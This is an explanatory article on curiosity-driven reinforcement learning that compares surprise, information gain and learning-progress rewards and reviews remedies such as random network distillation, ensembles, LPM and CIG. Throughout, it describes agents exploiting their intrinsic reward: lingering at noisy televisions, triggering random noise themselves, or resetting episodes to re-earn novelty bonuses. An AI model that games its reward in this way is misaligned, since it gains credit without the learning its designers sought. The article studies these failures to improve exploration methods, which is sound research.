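# Surprise without learning: how curiosity objectives are hacked by noise, resets, self-made puzzles and confirmed bias

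## What does it mean to seek surprise, and when is the surprise empty?

Curiosity-driven learning is a group of methods within reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from reward. An *agent* (such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller) acts in an *environment* (such as a maze). At each step, it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical *reward*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the expected sum of future rewards. Many environments run in *episodes* and return to a starting position after each one. Some agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.

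Curiosity is used when task rewards are rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a navigation task in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent has four actions. It earns +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else, and the episode stops after 2,100 steps. From the farthest room, even the best route takes about 350 steps. An agent that begins with random moves will rarely reach the vest, and until it does, every action earns zero, so the algorithm can't learn from the reward which actions are better.

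Designers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience, to the *extrinsic* reward of the task. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with two students, one who does the mathematics homework out of interest and one who does it for the grade. A popular intrinsic reward is some measure of surprise. Surprise marks where the world model predicts badly, and more experience there should improve its predictions, although a bad prediction doesn't prove that a better one is possible.

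### From errors to progress, and back to errors

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a controller that earned reward in proportion to the errors of its own world model. As the model learned a situation, its errors shrank, the reward fell, and the controller moved on to something it could not yet predict. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out the flaw in his own scheme. If the environment is partly random, the model keeps making errors and the controller keeps earning reward "although it cannot be expected that the world model will improve". Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, called the assumption behind the 1990 scheme optimistic and added that a pattern too complicated for the predictor has the same effect as true randomness.

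His replacement was to reward *learning progress*, the improvement of the predictions instead of the size of the errors. A second network, the confidence module, estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. The agent compares that estimate before and after learning from the new observation:

$$LP = \hat{e}_{\text{before}} - \hat{e}_{\text{after}}$$

The result is positive when the expected error falls and negative when it rises. On pure noise it averages about zero, because the expected error doesn't change. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes the same idea as a reduction of surprise over time. Schmidhuber likewise defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. He stipulated this definition for machines, though, and philosophers dispute what human curiosity aims at.

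He tested the method in an artificial two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. He measured the world model's squared error on the deterministic reactions alone, which is the right measure because no model can learn to predict the random ones. The error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, a large gain over a weak baseline. The paper includes no comparison with an agent rewarded for raw errors, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead.

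When deep reinforcement learning made it possible to train agents on raw images, a prominent line of work went back to rewarding prediction errors. Pathak and colleagues said they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they kept the 1990 reward but changed what the agent has to predict.

Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of each leaf, so an agent that earns reward for errors in predicting pixels can watch leaves forever. Their method, the *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, tries to remove the leaves from the prediction task. An encoder $\phi$ turns each game state $s_t$ (a few successive images) into a list of numbers, its *features*. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took in between, and the errors of this guess train the encoder. A forward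 model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The intrinsic reward is the *prediction error* of the forward model,

$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

that is, the squared distance between predicted and actual features, times a scaling constant. Leaves do not help anyone guess which way the agent turned. The encoder therefore has no reason to record them, and errors about leaves should drop out of the reward.

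The protection depends on noise being irrelevant to the agent's actions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted that such features may leave out things that matter to the agent but that it cannot immediately affect. The features can also fail in the opposite and worse way, by letting through randomness that the agent itself sets off, as Burda and colleagues demonstrated with a television under the agent's control.

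Seeking prediction error can still work. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without any game reward. The curious agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when they used an untrained random encoder. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, longer play produces more complicated patterns of bricks, and so more prediction error. They suggest that game designers lay out their games as a kind of curriculum, in which novelty and success go together. They also warn that game points are only a proxy for exploration. Points don't measure the quality of the world model either.

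### Surprisal, novelty and the movement of beliefs

Prediction error stands in for a more general quantity. If $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent gave to observation $o$ just before it came, the *surprisal* of $o$ is

$$S(o) = -\log_2 p(o).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event the agent gave probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event at 1/1024 has 10 bits, and a certain event has none. Burda and colleagues define their reward as the surprisal of the next features and compute it as a squared error, which amounts to assuming a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares eighteen measures from neuroscience and machine learning and shows that, under this assumption, squared error always rises and falls with surprisal. Prediction error therefore has the same problems as surprisal when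 used as a reward.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes surprisal for tracking "statistical rarity rather than genuine knowledge gain". It also discusses an obvious fix, *residual information surprise*, which measures only the gap between the observed surprisal and the lowest achievable surprisal. If every outcome on a dartboard is equally probable, the gap is zero on every throw. But computing the gap requires knowing the achievable minimum, which a curious agent in a new environment generally doesn't know.

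A *novelty bonus* avoids predictions altogether and counts visits. In its common form, with $N(s)$ for the number of times the agent has been in state $s$,

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root has a statistical motive. The typical error of an average over $N$ samples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gives this reason for a related bonus, $C\sqrt{\log T/N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ counts the tries of an action, $T$ is the agent's lifetime and $C$ sets the strength. A count is blind to whether there was anything to learn. A new room earns the full bonus even if the agent could have predicted every detail of it, and a screen of static offers a new state at every step.

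*Bayesian surprise* looks at beliefs instead. The agent holds a set of hypotheses $\nu$ about the environment, each with a weight $w(\nu)$, its probability. When $o$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to $o$, and divides by the average of those probabilities so that the weights again sum to one. Bayesian surprise is the distance between new and old weights:

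$$B(o) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(w(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,w\big) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu\mid o)}{w(\nu)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each hypothesis's probability changed. If no probability changes, it is zero. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who developed this measure of surprise, proposed a unit called the "wow", which *Novelty or Surprise?* describes as a doubling of a single hypothesis's probability.

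(Conventions differ. Modirshanechi and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, with the old beliefs first, and this changes the numbers.)

Bayesian surprise is known only once the observation has come. To choose an action, an agent needs the average over what might come, and this average is the *information gain* of the action:

$$IG = \sum_{o} p(o)\,B(o)$$

Here $p(o)$ is the agent's forecast, the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. Aslanides defines the gain as the drop in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a set of weights. The two definitions agree on average but can differ on a single observation.

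Aslanides also gives what is probably the clearest account of why surprisal differs from learning. In the agent's forecast, $p(o)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(o)$, a probability between 0 and 1 can come from the weights $w(\nu)$ or from the hypotheses' own predictions $\nu(o)$. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the agent does not know which hypothesis is true; this is *uncertainty*, and evidence can reduce it. If the hypotheses themselves give $o$ a probability between 0 and 1, the environment is *noisy*, and evidence cannot reduce the noise. In a deterministic environment, all surprisal comes from uncertainty, so seeking surprisal is equivalent to seeking knowledge, but this equivalence fails when the environment is noisy.

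### One coin, two rewards

A coin can keep surprising an agent without teaching it anything. Suppose the agent knows the coin is fair. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, so every flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, no matter how many came before. The information gain is exactly zero, because the agent has only one hypothesis, whose weight cannot change. Prediction error also stays constant. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best forecast is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. Learning progress is zero because the error never falls. A novelty bonus for seeing heads fades as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of heads seen so far, but it would fade in the same way if each flip taught the agent something.

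Now suppose the agent knows nothing about the coin's bias $\theta$, the probability of heads, and holds every value from 0 to 1 equally likely (a *uniform prior*). Its forecast for the first flip is again 1/2, so the surprisal is again 1 bit. But this time its beliefs move. If heads comes up, the density over $\theta$ changes from 1 everywhere to $2\theta$, which favours high values, and the Bayesian surprise is

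$$\int_0^1 2\theta\,\log_2(2\theta)\,d\theta = 1-\frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Tails gives the same by symmetry, so 0.28 bits is also the information gain of the flip. (With the divergence reversed, as in Modirshanechi and colleagues, the figure would be 0.44.)

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty about the observation that remains after the update. For the first flip, the one bit of surprisal splits into 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise and 0.72 bits of remaining uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is due to chance, and the agent would have faced it however much it knew about the coin.

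Later flips teach less. The table gives averages over all biases and all earlier outcomes, in bits.

| Flip | Surprisal, known fair coin | Information gain, known fair coin | Surprisal, unknown coin | Information gain, unknown coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

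In each row the last two columns differ by 0.72, which is the surprise due to chance. At the hundredth flip, an agent rewarded for surprisal still receives almost three quarters of its initial reward, but only about one percent of that comes from learning about the coin's bias. An agent rewarded for information gain has almost no reason to keep flipping by then.

The averages hide variation between individual flips. Suppose the first flip came up heads, so the agent now gives heads a probability of 2/3. A second head has a surprisal of 0.58 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.10 bits, while a tail has a surprisal of 1.58 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 0.38 bits. The two measures can therefore rise together within a single learning problem, which is why surprisal so often looks like a decent guide. The tail also leaves the agent less sure of the bias than it was after one head, raising the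 entropy of its beliefs by about 0.10 bits. Yet the same flip still counts as a gain under Bayesian surprise, which cannot be negative.

### When the surprise is empty

Surprise is *empty* when an agent collects intrinsic reward for it but its predictions of the world become no more accurate. A coin that the agent knows to be fair is the purest case, because each flip gives 1 bit of surprise, indefinitely, without improving the agent's predictions.

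The test has to cover a stretch of experience, because a single observation can mislead even a learner that updates correctly. For example, if the agent with the uniform prior flips a fair coin, its first forecast, 1/2, is correct. After one flip, it gives the side that came up a probability of 2/3, and its average surprisal on the next flip rises from 1 bit to 1.08. The agent has received 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise, but its forecast has become worse. The update was still correct, and further flips will tend to bring the forecast back towards 1/2. The surprise would be empty if the rewards kept coming and the forecast never recovered.

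The same example shows why the test refers to accuracy rather than to how far beliefs have moved or how confident the agent has become. Information gain is an expectation the agent computes from its own beliefs. It is a good guide to accuracy if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and if, as Aslanides assumes for his Bayesian agents, the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without these conditions, an agent can become very certain of something false.

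Surprise that leads to learning is not empty, even if what the agent learns is useless. An agent that somehow learned to predict the leaves would have wasted its designer's time, but its model of the world would have improved.

Surprise can be empty in four ways. With *noise*, the agent stays near a source of observations it can never learn to predict. With *resets*, its surroundings or its memory return to an earlier condition, and it is rewarded again for experience it has already had. With *self-made puzzles*, the agent creates the patterns it then discovers. For instance, it may scramble data and then restore the order to earn *compression progress*, a reward for finding shorter descriptions of stored data. With *biased updating*, it interprets evidence in favour of what it already believes, so its beliefs change and its confidence grows without its accuracy improving.

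An agent can "hack" its curiosity objective in two senses. In the first, the agent's own actions produce the worthless surprise, and the learning algorithm strengthens those actions because they raise the reward. Burda and colleagues observe that an agent which is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". In the second, the surprise comes from the environment. The agent in front of the leaves did nothing to make them move. Pathak and colleagues speak of an "artificial curiosity trap" in which exploration stalls because the agent cannot tell that some things are beyond modelling. Neither case requires anything like an intention to cheat, and it may be impossible to distinguish them from the reward record alone, since in both the intrinsic reward stays high while the world model does not improve. The remedies can still differ, because taking away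 the agent's control over a random source stops it from producing surprise but does not stop the leaves from surprising it.

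## Why does random noise hold a surprise-seeking agent?

Random noise holds a surprise-seeking agent because its reward never runs out. An agent's prediction error has two causes. One is ignorance, which shrinks as the world model gains experience. The other is chance, which would remain even if the model were perfect. Suppose that after action $a$ in state $s$ the agent observes a number $o = g(s,a) + \epsilon$, where $g(s,a)$ is the predictable part and $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the model predicts $f(s,a)$, its expected squared error is

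$$\mathbb{E}\big[(o-f)^2\big] = (g-f)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Training brings $f$ closer to $g$, so $(g-f)^2$ falls towards zero while $\sigma^2$ doesn't change. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the standard terms *epistemic* uncertainty for the part due to ignorance and *aleatoric* uncertainty for the part due to chance.

Suppose a corridor in a maze gives the agent a reward of 8 on the first visit, and the reward halves with each later visit, while a flickering television gives 1 per step. By the fifth visit the corridor gives only 0.5, and its rewards will never total more than 16, however often the agent returns. The television gives 16 every 16 steps for as long as the agent stays. Unexplored corridors further on may give 8 again, but to reach them the agent has to cross places it has already visited, where it earns almost nothing. An agent trained to maximise the sum of future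 rewards can therefore end up staying at the television with half the maze unexplored.

Rewarding surprisal has the same effect. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect world model, a step's expected reward equals its entropy (the average surprisal of its outcomes), so the agent will look for the most random steps it can find.

### The television in the maze

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. It was a common thought experiment by 2018, when Burda and colleagues built a noisy TV because they had not seen the effect in any of their games.

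The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned +1 for reaching the goal. Agents that learned from the goal reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also earned reward for prediction errors typically ended up reaching it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning both for agents with features from an inverse model and for agents with features from an untrained random encoder. With long enough training, though, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

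Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) wrote in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a Google blog post about the experiment, that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the television "forever". The maze experiment did not show this, though an endless reward might lead one to expect it. The goal reward may explain the escapes, since an agent that happened to reach the goal had something else to learn from. The published curves track only how much goal reward the agents earned, so they show the delay but not how much of it the agents spent changing channels.

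### Noise the agent meets and noise it sets off

Hou and colleagues distinguish *state noise*, where the agent comes across a television that is already on, from *action-triggered noise*, where the agent changes the picture, for instance with a remote control.

The encoder in Pathak and colleagues' Intrinsic Curiosity Module is trained only to help an inverse model guess the agent's action, so its features exclude details that don't help, such as leaves moving in a breeze. A television with a remote control does affect the features, because a changed picture suggests that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes one image at a time, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features of each image include some information about what was on the screen. Training therefore brings the random pictures into the features. The forward model then has to predict the next random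 picture, and it keeps failing.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested this case on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. The noise was triggered by "drop", an action that was useless for the task. In two tasks, the action repainted the visible floor in random colours, and in the third it changed the colour of an orb. The agent controlled when the colours changed but not which colours appeared. It received no reward for solving the task, and the researchers counted how often it solved the task while exploring. With the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, successes dropped to nearly zero on all three tasks.

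Hou and colleagues found a similar collapse in MountainCar, a simulation of a car on a hill in which the state is the car's position and speed. They added a control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent with inverse-model features covered 91% of the state space without this control and 13% with it.

### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda, Edwards and two co-authors published in the same year as the maze experiment, avoids predicting the future altogether. A network $f^*$ with random, fixed weights turns each state into a list of numbers. Another network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits, and its remaining error is the reward:

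$$r_t = \big\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f^*(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The same picture always produces the same output, so chance no longer affects what $\hat f$ has to learn. If a television has thirty channels with one fixed picture each, $\hat f$ can eventually learn all thirty outputs. Changing channels then stops producing reward, even though the next channel is still unpredictable. RND also takes little compute, since it needs no world model and trains only one additional network.

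RND is in effect a novelty bonus for images. Like other novelty bonuses, it keeps rewarding the agent for watching static, unless the predictor $\hat f$ generalises from old static to new. In Joseph and colleagues' noisy MiniGrid tasks, RND agents did no better than agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

Savinov and Lillicrap describe another remedy with the same weakness. Their agent stores past observations in a memory and earns reward only when the current observation is far from everything stored there. They measure distance with a network trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together in time. Once every show is in memory, the agent earns little reward for watching the television, but the remedy works only if the shows repeat.

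*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time an RND agent loses to noise. The maze was an 11 by 11 unit square with four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The agent's state included an extra coordinate, which took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was zero elsewhere.

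The RND agent received rewards for both novelty and reaching the goal. The researchers compared it with a *goal-conditioned* agent, which receives no rewards but is given a goal state to reach. This agent learns a representation of states from the order in which it visits them, and it heads for states whose representations are similar to the goal's. At first, almost every state's representation is similar to the goal's. As the agent explores a region without finding the goal, the representations of the states there become less similar to the goal's, and the agent moves on.

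The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. With noise, the RND agent's success rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-conditioned agent's fell by about 8% from 98%.

The researchers also divided the state space into cells and counted how many each agent visited in 300,000 steps. Without noise there were 121 cells, of which the RND agent visited 82% and the goal-conditioned agent 90%. Adding the random coordinate raised the number of cells to 371, of which the RND agent visited 91% and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. The 250 extra cells differ from the original ones only in a random number, so judging exploration by coverage alone would wrongly favor the RND agent.

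The difference in how much success the two agents lost is weak evidence, because it is only about three points, each average may come from as few as five runs, and the agents differ in much more than their response to novelty. Things other than randomness can also distract an RND agent. In a companion test, the agent could move freely along the additional coordinate, which was irrelevant to the goal, and the RND agent covered 65% of the cells, against 40% for the goal-conditioned agent. Neither test gave the agent a remote control. Goal-conditioning also doesn't fix curiosity in general, because it needs a goal. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a simplified version of their agent a goal that did not exist, it explored the whole maze and then wandered at random.

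### Disagreement between several models

An agent can also keep predicting the future and earn reward for something other than error. In *ensemble disagreement*, it trains $M$ world models that start from different random weights, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. With $d$ predicted features and $f_k$ for the prediction of model $k$,

$$r_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f_k(s_t,a_t)_i\big].$$

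In an unfamiliar place, the models' predictions differ because training has not yet corrected their different starting points. For a fair coin, every model that minimises squared error ends up predicting 0.5. Each model is still wrong on every flip, but their predictions are identical, so the variance between them is zero.

In the noisy MiniGrid tasks of Joseph and colleagues, only the two agents that relied purely on ensembles kept a substantial number of successes. Joseph and colleagues call this method immune to noise by construction, but that is too strong, because the models' predictions coincide only once the models have seen enough of the noise, and until then the noise still produces reward. In the MountainCar test of Hou and colleagues, an ensemble agent lost a third of its coverage. The method also multiplies the computation needed for prediction, since the agent has to train and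 run several models (five in the tests by Joseph and colleagues). And because the models usually share their data and architecture, they may all settle on the same wrong prediction, and then the agent gets no reward in a place where it still has much to learn.

The Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA) needs only one network, which predicts both the next state and the variance of its own error. The agent's reward is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. If the variance estimate is right and the multiple is one, noise gives zero reward on average. But the network has to learn the variance from the same random observations, and until it does, the agent can prefer noise to things it could learn.

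### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues went back to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement, partly because experiments suggest that people monitor their own learning progress. Their method, *Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM), uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error, $\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$, where $\tau$ counts the updates of the model. An error model, $g_\phi$, learns from a queue of recent errors how large an error to expect from the previous version of the dynamics model, given the same observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The reward is

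$$r_t = g_\phi^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}(o_{t+1}),$$

the error expected before the last update minus the error observed after it. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, updates both networks and continues. Until the queue is full, it earns no intrinsic reward.

Because of the logarithm, the reward measures proportional improvement. An update that halves the error gives a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whether the error fell from 8 to 4 or from 0.02 to 0.01. On static, the reward averages about zero, as in Schmidhuber's scheme, although it can be positive or negative on single steps.

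Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this reward is at least $IG/c$, where $IG$ is the information gain about the model's parameters and $c$ is a positive constant, and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish this. It guarantees a large reward when the gain is large, but it also allows a large reward when the gain is small. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere, which poorly describes photographs that appear at the press of a button. Hou and colleagues concede that they can't easily analyse what happens without this assumption, and rely on experiments instead.

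The simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were temporarily higher for the random transition. EDT, a method that rewards distance from remembered states, gave a higher reward for the random transition throughout.

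The researchers then let agents explore a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited the most places in both, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Hou and colleagues write that LPM also led in the maze without noise, but their own figures put it slightly behind EDT. They report 1,276 places for EDT as the best result there, and LPM's average of 1,347.6 over the three versions implies about 1,269 for LPM.

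MountainCar gives a less flattering picture. The table shows the percentage of the state space that agents covered, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the reward | Without noise | With action-triggered noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| Distance from remembered states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
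| Scaled distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 | 64% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38% |
| Error minus predicted variance (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Error on inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

LPM's coverage fell the least when noise was added, but four of the other six methods covered more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble under noise is also uncertain, because its results varied widely between runs (67.0 ± 14.6, against 61.0 ± 5.0 for the ensemble).

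In Atari games, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions that displayed random photographs. LPM did best in four of the six games. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, whereas EME, the best method in Space Invaders without noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least twice as many. LPM requires only moderate additional computation, since it trains two networks while an ensemble trains several.

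### Conditional Information Gain

Theorists have proved that noise does not attract idealised agents that seek information gain and can compute it exactly. An agent that uses a deep network can't compute it exactly, because it would need a probability for every possible setting of the network's weights. Joseph and colleagues approximate information gain with an ensemble of five models and call the result *Conditional Information Gain* (CIG).

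CIG also deals with repetition. The agent plans by imagining short futures of 15 steps, called *rollouts*, inside its world model. If the models disagree about one junction in a maze, a rollout that crosses the junction five times counts the disagreement five times, although the later crossings would teach the agent little. CIG therefore subtracts what the earlier steps of the rollout already cover.

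For step $t$ of a rollout, let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between the prediction of model $k$ and the average prediction. The overlap between the disagreements at steps $j$ and $t$ is

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)}\cdot\delta_k^{(t)},$$

and $K_{tt}$ is the total disagreement at step $t$. The reward is

$$r_t = \log\Big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_{<t}^{\top}\,\tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_{<t}\Big).$$

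Here $\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise per feature and $d$ is the number of features. The vector $\mathbf{k}_{<t}$ contains the overlaps of step $t$ with the earlier steps, and the matrix $\tilde K_{<t}$ contains the overlaps among the earlier steps, with $\sigma^2 d$ added to the diagonal.

In a two-step rollout where each step has a disagreement of 4 and $\sigma^2 d = 1$, the reward for the first step is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If the disagreement at the second step is unrelated to the first, the second reward is also 1.61. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, the formula subtracts $4^2/5 = 3.2$ from the second disagreement, and the second reward is only $\ln 1.8 \approx 0.59$. Once the models have seen a noisy television often enough, their predictions for it all agree, so the disagreement is zero and the reward is $\ln 1 = 0$, the lowest possible in this example.

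The formula is only loosely related to true information gain. With five models, an observation can at most reveal which one is right, which is worth no more than $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. When the models predict hundreds of features, one observation will typically reach this limit, leaving nothing to reward for the rest of the rollout. Joseph and colleagues solved this by reducing the detailed covariances between predictions to the single numbers $K_{jt}$. Without this step, an agent in one of their mazes stopped making progress early in training. They acknowledge that the step means the objective is no longer a bound on information gain. The method also uses the same $\sigma^2$ for all states, so strong noise in one room would reduce the contrast between rewards everywhere.

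Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, with five runs per method and task and no task reward. Besides MiniGrid, the tasks included a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm that could move cubes, press buttons and open a drawer. Five of the tasks contained noise that the agent itself triggered. In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, CIG did best, followed by Plan2Explore, an agent rewarded for plain ensemble disagreement. The other five methods almost never succeeded. In the noisy robot maze, one of the robot's controls changed the colours of the walls. There, CIG kept nearly all of its coverage, Plan2Explore lost some, and RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module barely left the start.

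CIG and Plan2Explore use the same ensemble, which probably provides most of the protection against noise. CIG's own contribution is clearest where rollouts repeat themselves. In a MiniGrid task with seven rooms in a row and no noise, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.

Joseph and colleagues estimate that CIG has a probability above 0.79 of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task. They also write that CIG was in the top group on every task, but their results seem to contradict this. In one noise-free MiniGrid task, a method that rewards visiting varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG. In a button puzzle where pressing the centre button changed the robot's appearance, a method that multiplies an episodic bonus by ensemble disagreement did best. It even did better with the noise than without it, and the researchers have no clear explanation for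 this.

CIG takes about 10% longer to run than Plan2Explore, and a single run took around 20 hours on one graphics card. Part of the computation grows with the cube of the rollout length, so the method may become too slow for agents that learn from episodes of hundreds of steps. Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues compared CIG with LPM, and their test environments differ too much to rank the two methods.

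### When slow learning looks like noise

Something predictable can also hold a surprise-seeking agent if the agent cannot learn to predict it. Savinov and Lillicrap placed an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in a 3D maze and asked it to find a valuable item. The software gave every agent a laser-like gadget that was useless for this task, and the agent spent its time firing it at the walls. The marks on the wall were predictable in theory, but predicting them apparently required more knowledge of physics than the agent could acquire. According to Burda and colleagues, a predictable environment can have the same effect as a random one if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple for the pattern, or the observations leave out part of the state.

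The remedies handle such cases differently from prediction error, but not always better. An agent rewarded for errors stays at the wall because its errors remain large. An LPM agent would leave because its errors hardly shrink from one update to the next, even if it could learn the marks with ten times the practice. An ensemble agent would also leave if its models were too simple for the physics and all converged on the same average. Leaving is right if the agent could never learn the pattern, but if it eventually would have, the same protection that frees it from the television makes it give up too early. The agent can't tell the two cases apart from its errors alone, because errors can stay equally flat whether the marks are random or follow a pattern that the model has barely begun to learn.

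## How can a reset make old experience pay again?

Most training environments restart many times. After a reset, an agent can earn reward for old experience again if its reward no longer depends on whether it has already had that experience. Four different events are called resets or have the same effect.

| Event | Does old experience pay again? |
|---|---|
| The world returns to its start, and the agent's model and records stay intact | No, the start is dull |
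| The program also erases the record behind a novelty bonus | Yes, in full |
| The agent's model has forgotten the start in the meantime | Yes, to the extent that it has forgotten |
| The program builds a new level | The level is new, but it may teach nothing that holds on the next one |

### When only the world starts over

An agent that has begun the same video game thousands of times can predict the opening scenes well. If its reward is its prediction error, it gets little reward there, so losing the game and starting over reduces its reward.

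Burda and colleagues used this fact in their study of 54 environments. A learning algorithm normally receives a "done" signal at the end of an episode and counts no reward beyond it. They removed the signal because it can leak information about the task and so produce behaviour that has nothing to do with curiosity. With the signal in place, an agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive learns to survive, which is enough for a high score in Breakout. An agent that receives negative rewards learns to end the episode as fast as it can.

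Without the signal, the agent's *return* includes rewards from the next game. The return is the sum of future rewards that the agent learns to maximise, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The agent then has reason to avoid death only if the scenes after it are boring. Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying, and attribute this to the predictable start of each game. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the uniform wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times. This explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the Breakout scores whether the agents were avoiding the fresh wall or seeking the complicated brick patterns that come with longer play.

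### Ten rooms and an erased record

An *episodic bonus* is a novelty bonus whose record of visited states starts empty in every episode. *Never Give Up* (2020), which combines such a bonus with an optional lifetime component, points out that a state the agent has visited thousands of times gets the same episodic bonus as a completely new one if both are equally novel within the current episode.

Suppose a building has ten rooms in a row, each one step from the last, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for its first visit to each room in an episode. An eleventh room lies 40 steps beyond the tenth. The agent can end the episode at any time, which takes one step. If it tours the ten rooms and resets, it earns 10 in 11 steps, or 0.91 per step. If it walks on to the eleventh room, it earns 11 in 50 steps, or 0.22 per step. An agent that maximises reward per step will therefore tour the same ten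 rooms forever, and it will keep earning the reward even after its model can predict them and they no longer surprise it.

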